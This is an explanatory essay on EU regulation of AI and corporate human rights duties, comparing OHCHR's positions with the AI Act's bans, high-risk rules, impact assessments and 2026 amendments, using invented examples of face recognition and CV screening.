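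Under the UNGPs, the vendor should have asked before the sale who would be on the list and what the police would do after a match. It should have tested whether the software makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups. It could also have locked the setting and made the software keep a record of every search. Once it learns about the protest organisers, it should press the police to remove them from the list, in line with OHCHR B-Tech's advice. It has some leverage because the police need its updates. If the vendor's own engineers recommended the looser setting, it has probably contributed to the false matches and should help compensate the people affected.

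Under the 2024 text, the vendor would have been large enough to have due diligence duties. It would have had to look at how its contractors treated the workers who labelled the photographs, and at any distributor acting on its behalf. If the software made more mistakes with darker-skinned people, that might have counted as a harm from the vendor's own design. But the customer decided to track protest organisers, and the directive would probably not have required the vendor to respond to that decision. The maximum fine for breaching the duties it did have would have been at least €40 million.

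After Omnibus I, the vendor is below both thresholds and has no duties under the directive, even towards the people who labelled its photographs. Its responsibilities under the UNGPs have not changed.

If the vendor doubled in size, to 6,000 employees and a turnover of €1.6 billion, the directive would cover it again. The maximum fine would be €48 million, compared with at least €80 million under the 2024 text. The protest organisers would be no better off, because the police force's use of the software would still fall outside the chain of activities as defined in 2024, and that definition matters more to them than all the cuts made in 2026.

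The European Union lets public buyers, such as police forces, consider a company's compliance with the directive when they award contracts, even if the company complies voluntarily. But a police force that wants to track protesters is unlikely to choose its supplier on that basis. Binding limits on how it uses the software would have to come from other laws, such as the AI Act.

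## OHCHR on the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the CSDDD, the AI Act covers what customers do with a product. It puts duties on the deployer, who uses an AI system, as well as on the provider, who develops it or puts it on the market. The police force that added protest organisers to its list would be a deployer, and the Act would generally prohibit it from using live face recognition to look for them at a railway station.

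The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but carry most of the Act's duties, including risk management, checks on data and human oversight. Some other systems carry only transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. Most software, such as a spam filter, carries almost no duties. A system is high-risk if it forms part of a product that already needs outside safety testing, such as a lift, or if it serves a listed purpose in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy.

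On 8 November 2023, High Commissioner Volker Türk wrote to the three EU institutions negotiating the Act, a month before they reached a deal. Türk (2023), in *Open letter to European Union highlights issues with AI Act*, praised the EU's ambition and attached an annex with OHCHR's analysis. The letter has more authority than a B-Tech paper because the High Commissioner signed it, but it does not bind the EU. Much of it backed positions that the European Parliament already held, so similarities between the letter and the final law do not show that Türk persuaded anyone. In Amnesty International's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), 70 civil society groups cited his support for the Parliament's bans.

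### Who decides what is high-risk

Türk wanted lawmakers to define risk by a system's actual or foreseeable effects on human rights, not only by technical or safety criteria. The EU partly did this by listing several of the eight areas, such as asylum and public benefits, to protect people's rights rather than their physical safety. But a system's effects count only if it falls within a listed area. The companion app that encourages teenagers to harm themselves would probably not be high-risk, because none of the eight areas covers it, although the Act's ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities might apply. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas but cannot add a ninth area.

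The letter also opposed a proposal to let companies decide for themselves that their systems were not high-risk. Türk warned that this would create legal uncertainty and weaken enforcement. The EU adopted the idea anyway, with limits. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk and does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
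- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A provider can never exempt a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to judge or predict things about them. A provider that exempts any other system must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database.

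Industry wanted a narrower high-risk class. DOT Europe (2023), which represents internet companies, argued that profiling should count as high-risk only when it has significant legal effects on individuals. This argument has some merit. A job site that suggests vacancies based on someone's search history is profiling them, as is software that rejects their application, but the rejection can do them much more harm. If both carry the same duties, a small job site may stop suggesting vacancies. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo has argued more broadly that the EU is overregulating AI.

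Suggestions can still do harm. One interviewee told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) that such systems recommend transport jobs more often to men and healthcare jobs more often to women. The complaint that the rules are unclear is stronger than the complaint that they are too broad. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an appliedAI review of more than 100 AI systems used in businesses, which found 18% to be high-risk and could not classify about 40%. That review came out before lawmakers had agreed on the exemption, which was meant to reduce this uncertainty.

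FRA's interviews suggest that the exemption may have moved the uncertainty instead of removing it. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the agency interviewed 38 people in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Of these, 26 worked for organisations that develop or use AI and 12 were experts. They discussed systems for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, most of which FRA thought likely to be high-risk. Interviewees sometimes disagreed about how to classify the same system. One thought a system could not be high-risk because it did not process personal data, but the Act does not use that test. The provider of a system that assesses young children's reading considered the assessment a narrow procedural task.

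The sample was small and anonymous, and FRA does not present it as representative. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, and the interviewees had no official guidance on classification. Even so, their misunderstandings are the ones one would expect given Türk's objection, and the people who hold them will make the decision.

### What the EU banned

The letter supported limits or bans on five uses of AI. Article 5 deals with all of them, and its original bans have applied since February 2025.

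| Use of AI | Türk's position | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition and other remote biometric surveillance | Strict limits, or a ban where appropriate | Bans live use by police in public places, except to find victims or missing people, prevent attacks or find suspects in serious crimes |
| Sorting people by biometric data | Ban | Bans inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs or sexual orientation, but not gender |
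| Inferring emotions | Ban | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predicting individual crime | Ban | Bans predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases | Ban | Bans scraping from the internet or CCTV |

Only the ban on scraping closely matches the letter. An employer may not use software meant to read a job applicant's emotions, but a border authority may use it on an asylum seeker, as a high-risk system. Türk objected to such tools partly because they often lack a scientific basis. If he is right, they are no more accurate at a border than in an office, and an asylum seeker has more to lose from an error than a job applicant does.

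The AI Act bans crime prediction based solely on profiling, but software that combines profiling with other evidence is classed as high-risk and remains legal. One such system in FRA's study assesses the risks prisoners pose, including reoffending. An expert said it appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk scores, while an organisation using it said audits had found no bias.

Türk also opposed a blanket exemption for national security, and exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The EU kept the national security exemption. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a state agency or a private contractor uses them. An intelligence service can therefore use live face recognition at a demonstration without breaching the Act, although other laws may restrict it. If the police use the same software to investigate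 ordinary crime, the Act applies.

The AI Act does not give police and border authorities a general exemption, but it does allow them more secrecy. Information about their high-risk systems goes into a non-public section of the EU database. An asylum seeker may be entitled to the Act's safeguards without learning that such a system was involved in her case.

### Fundamental rights impact assessments

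A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is the part of the Act closest to human rights due diligence. Türk strongly supported the Parliament's proposal to require one from both public and private deployers. In his view, a meaningful FRIA should:

- cover the entire life cycle of the AI system
- use clear parameters for assessing effects on rights
- make the results transparent
- include the people affected
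- involve independent public authorities.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act adopts some of this. It sets fairly clear parameters for the assessment, in which deployers must describe how, how long and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong. Deployers make the assessment before first using the system and update it if something changes, so it covers the period of use but not the system's development. An independent authority receives the results but takes no part in the assessment. Public authorities must also register a summary, which the public can read except in areas such as policing and migration. Article 27 does not require deployers to consult the people affected.

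The Act differs most from the letter in who has the duty. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so most private companies are exempt.

Türk had anticipated the objection that such assessments were unrealistic, writing that B-Tech's work with leading AI companies showed the assessments to be the "art of the feasible". This is weak evidence, because companies work with B-Tech voluntarily and leading AI companies can afford specialist staff. Their example shows that a rich and willing company can carry out an assessment, but not that the assessment prevents harm or that a town council could do the same. Türk also named no companies and gave no results.

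FRA's study covered a more ordinary group of organisations, and none of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly checked data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also looked for discrimination. Nobody from a provider or deployer in employment mentioned the right to engage in work, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. One organisation that used AI in employment had measured bias by gender and age. Awareness of the problem increased, but no new processes or policies followed.

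These interviews do not prove Türk wrong, because the organisations had no legal duty to assess rights and no official template, and several asked for one. One expert described a shortened questionnaire that already helped clients consider 50 rights. The interviews suggest that most organisations do not carry out these assessments voluntarily, but it is still unknown whether they would do them well under a legal duty.

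### A private employer that screens CVs

In this invented example, a private logistics company receives 10,000 job applications a year and buys an AI system that scores CVs and passes the best ones to a recruiter. The system passes 30% of applicants with an unbroken work history, but only 18% of the 2,000 applicants with a gap of a year or more, many of whom were ill or caring for children. If the system passed them at the 30% rate, 600 would reach the recruiter instead of 360.

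Under the FRIA that Türk described, the company would look for this problem before using the system and keep looking afterwards. It would talk to people returning to work after an illness or parental leave, who could probably guess that gaps would count against them. An equality body could check the method. The company would then publish the results, which a rejected applicant could use to challenge the decision.

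Under Article 27, the company does not have to do any of this, because it is private and does not provide a public service. A city council that used the same software to hire drivers would have to carry out a FRIA. The applicants face the same risk in both cases, so the rule is hard to reconcile with Türk's view that duties should follow from effects on people's rights.

The Act's other rules would give the applicants some protection. Scoring CVs is profiling, so the provider could not exempt the system. The provider would have to manage risks to fundamental rights and check its data for bias. The employer would have to assign a competent person to oversee the system and tell applicants that it was using it. But FRA points out that providers have limited insight into how customers use their systems. The provider might have tested for bias by gender and ethnicity but not considered career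 gaps.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus on AI

Many of these duties depend on technical standards. A provider that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, so the people who write the standards strongly influence what the law means in practice. Türk asked for free public access to the standards and related documents, meaningful participation for all stakeholders, judicial oversight, and material support for groups that could not afford to take part. The Act is much less specific and requires those involved to seek balanced representation and effective participation.

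The standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the Act. Lawmakers gave both delays as reasons for the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which is separate from the Omnibus that cut back the CSDDD. They adopted it on 8 July 2026, less than a month before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It moved the duties for systems in the eight listed areas, including the FRIA, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

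For some systems the delay could be permanent. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the new date unless its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling the same model. If the logistics company's CV software goes on sale in November 2027 and its design stays the same, neither the provider nor the company will have to meet those duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

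The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed abolishing the registration of systems that providers exempt from the high-risk class. Lawmakers kept the registration but no longer require providers to include a summary of their reasons or the countries where they offer the system. A journalist will be able to see that a provider claims its software performs a "preparatory task", for example, but not why. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment. The lawmakers' version is better for accountability than the Commission's proposal, but it leaves outsiders with little to check.

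Two smaller changes also affect oversight. Deployers may now copy relevant parts of a data protection assessment into their FRIA. This avoids duplicate work, and FRA had recommended letting deployers refer to those findings. But FRA's interviews showed that many organisations consider only data protection, and the change could make it easier for them to continue doing so. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, must now request documents kept under the Act through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay.

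It is unclear whether OHCHR commented on these changes, as it had on the cuts to the CSDDD.

### Bans and the preference for process

The Digital Omnibus on AI also banned "nudifier" systems, which create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

The need for this amendment supports the argument by people around B-Tech that fixed lists go out of date quickly and that laws should require a process instead. The 2024 bans did not mention nudifiers, and lawmakers took two years to add them. Türk's support for a list of bans therefore seems to conflict with advice from his own office's project.

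But a company that only sells a tool that digitally undresses people without their consent would have no product left if it removed the harm. Türk made a similar case for bans, because he thought some tools were so intrusive and unreliable that they threatened basic legal guarantees.

The nudifier ban also shows how a law can combine the two approaches. Under the European Union's text, the provider of a general image generator breaks the ban only if intimate images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider therefore has to think about misuse in advance, take precautions and respond to reports of abuse, which is close to due diligence on how customers use a product. A business or public body that deliberately uses the generator to make such images breaks the ban whatever the safeguards. The ban does not cover individuals who do so for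 personal, non-professional purposes, because the Act does not count them as deployers, but other laws, including criminal law, may apply.

This ban will probably hold up better over time than the one on crime prediction, which prohibits a method and can be avoided by a vendor that adds another kind of evidence. This ban prohibits a harm and leaves companies to work out how to prevent it. Bans of this kind conflict much less with due diligence.

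### Türk's statements in 2026

Türk continued to support both. His report of 18 June 2026 covered states' duties throughout an AI system's life cycle and treated human rights due diligence as the foundation, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026). In September 2026 he called for international red lines on AI and for independent verification.

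International red lines could reach further than Article 5, which does not stop a European company from selling a banned system to a government outside the EU. Independent verification would address a weakness throughout the AI Act's high-risk rules, which let most providers of systems in the eight areas certify their own compliance and leave deployers to write their own FRIAs. FRA concluded that self-assessment works properly only alongside oversight by independent bodies with enough funding and expertise in fundamental rights, and it warned that some of the bodies taking on this work may lack the resources.
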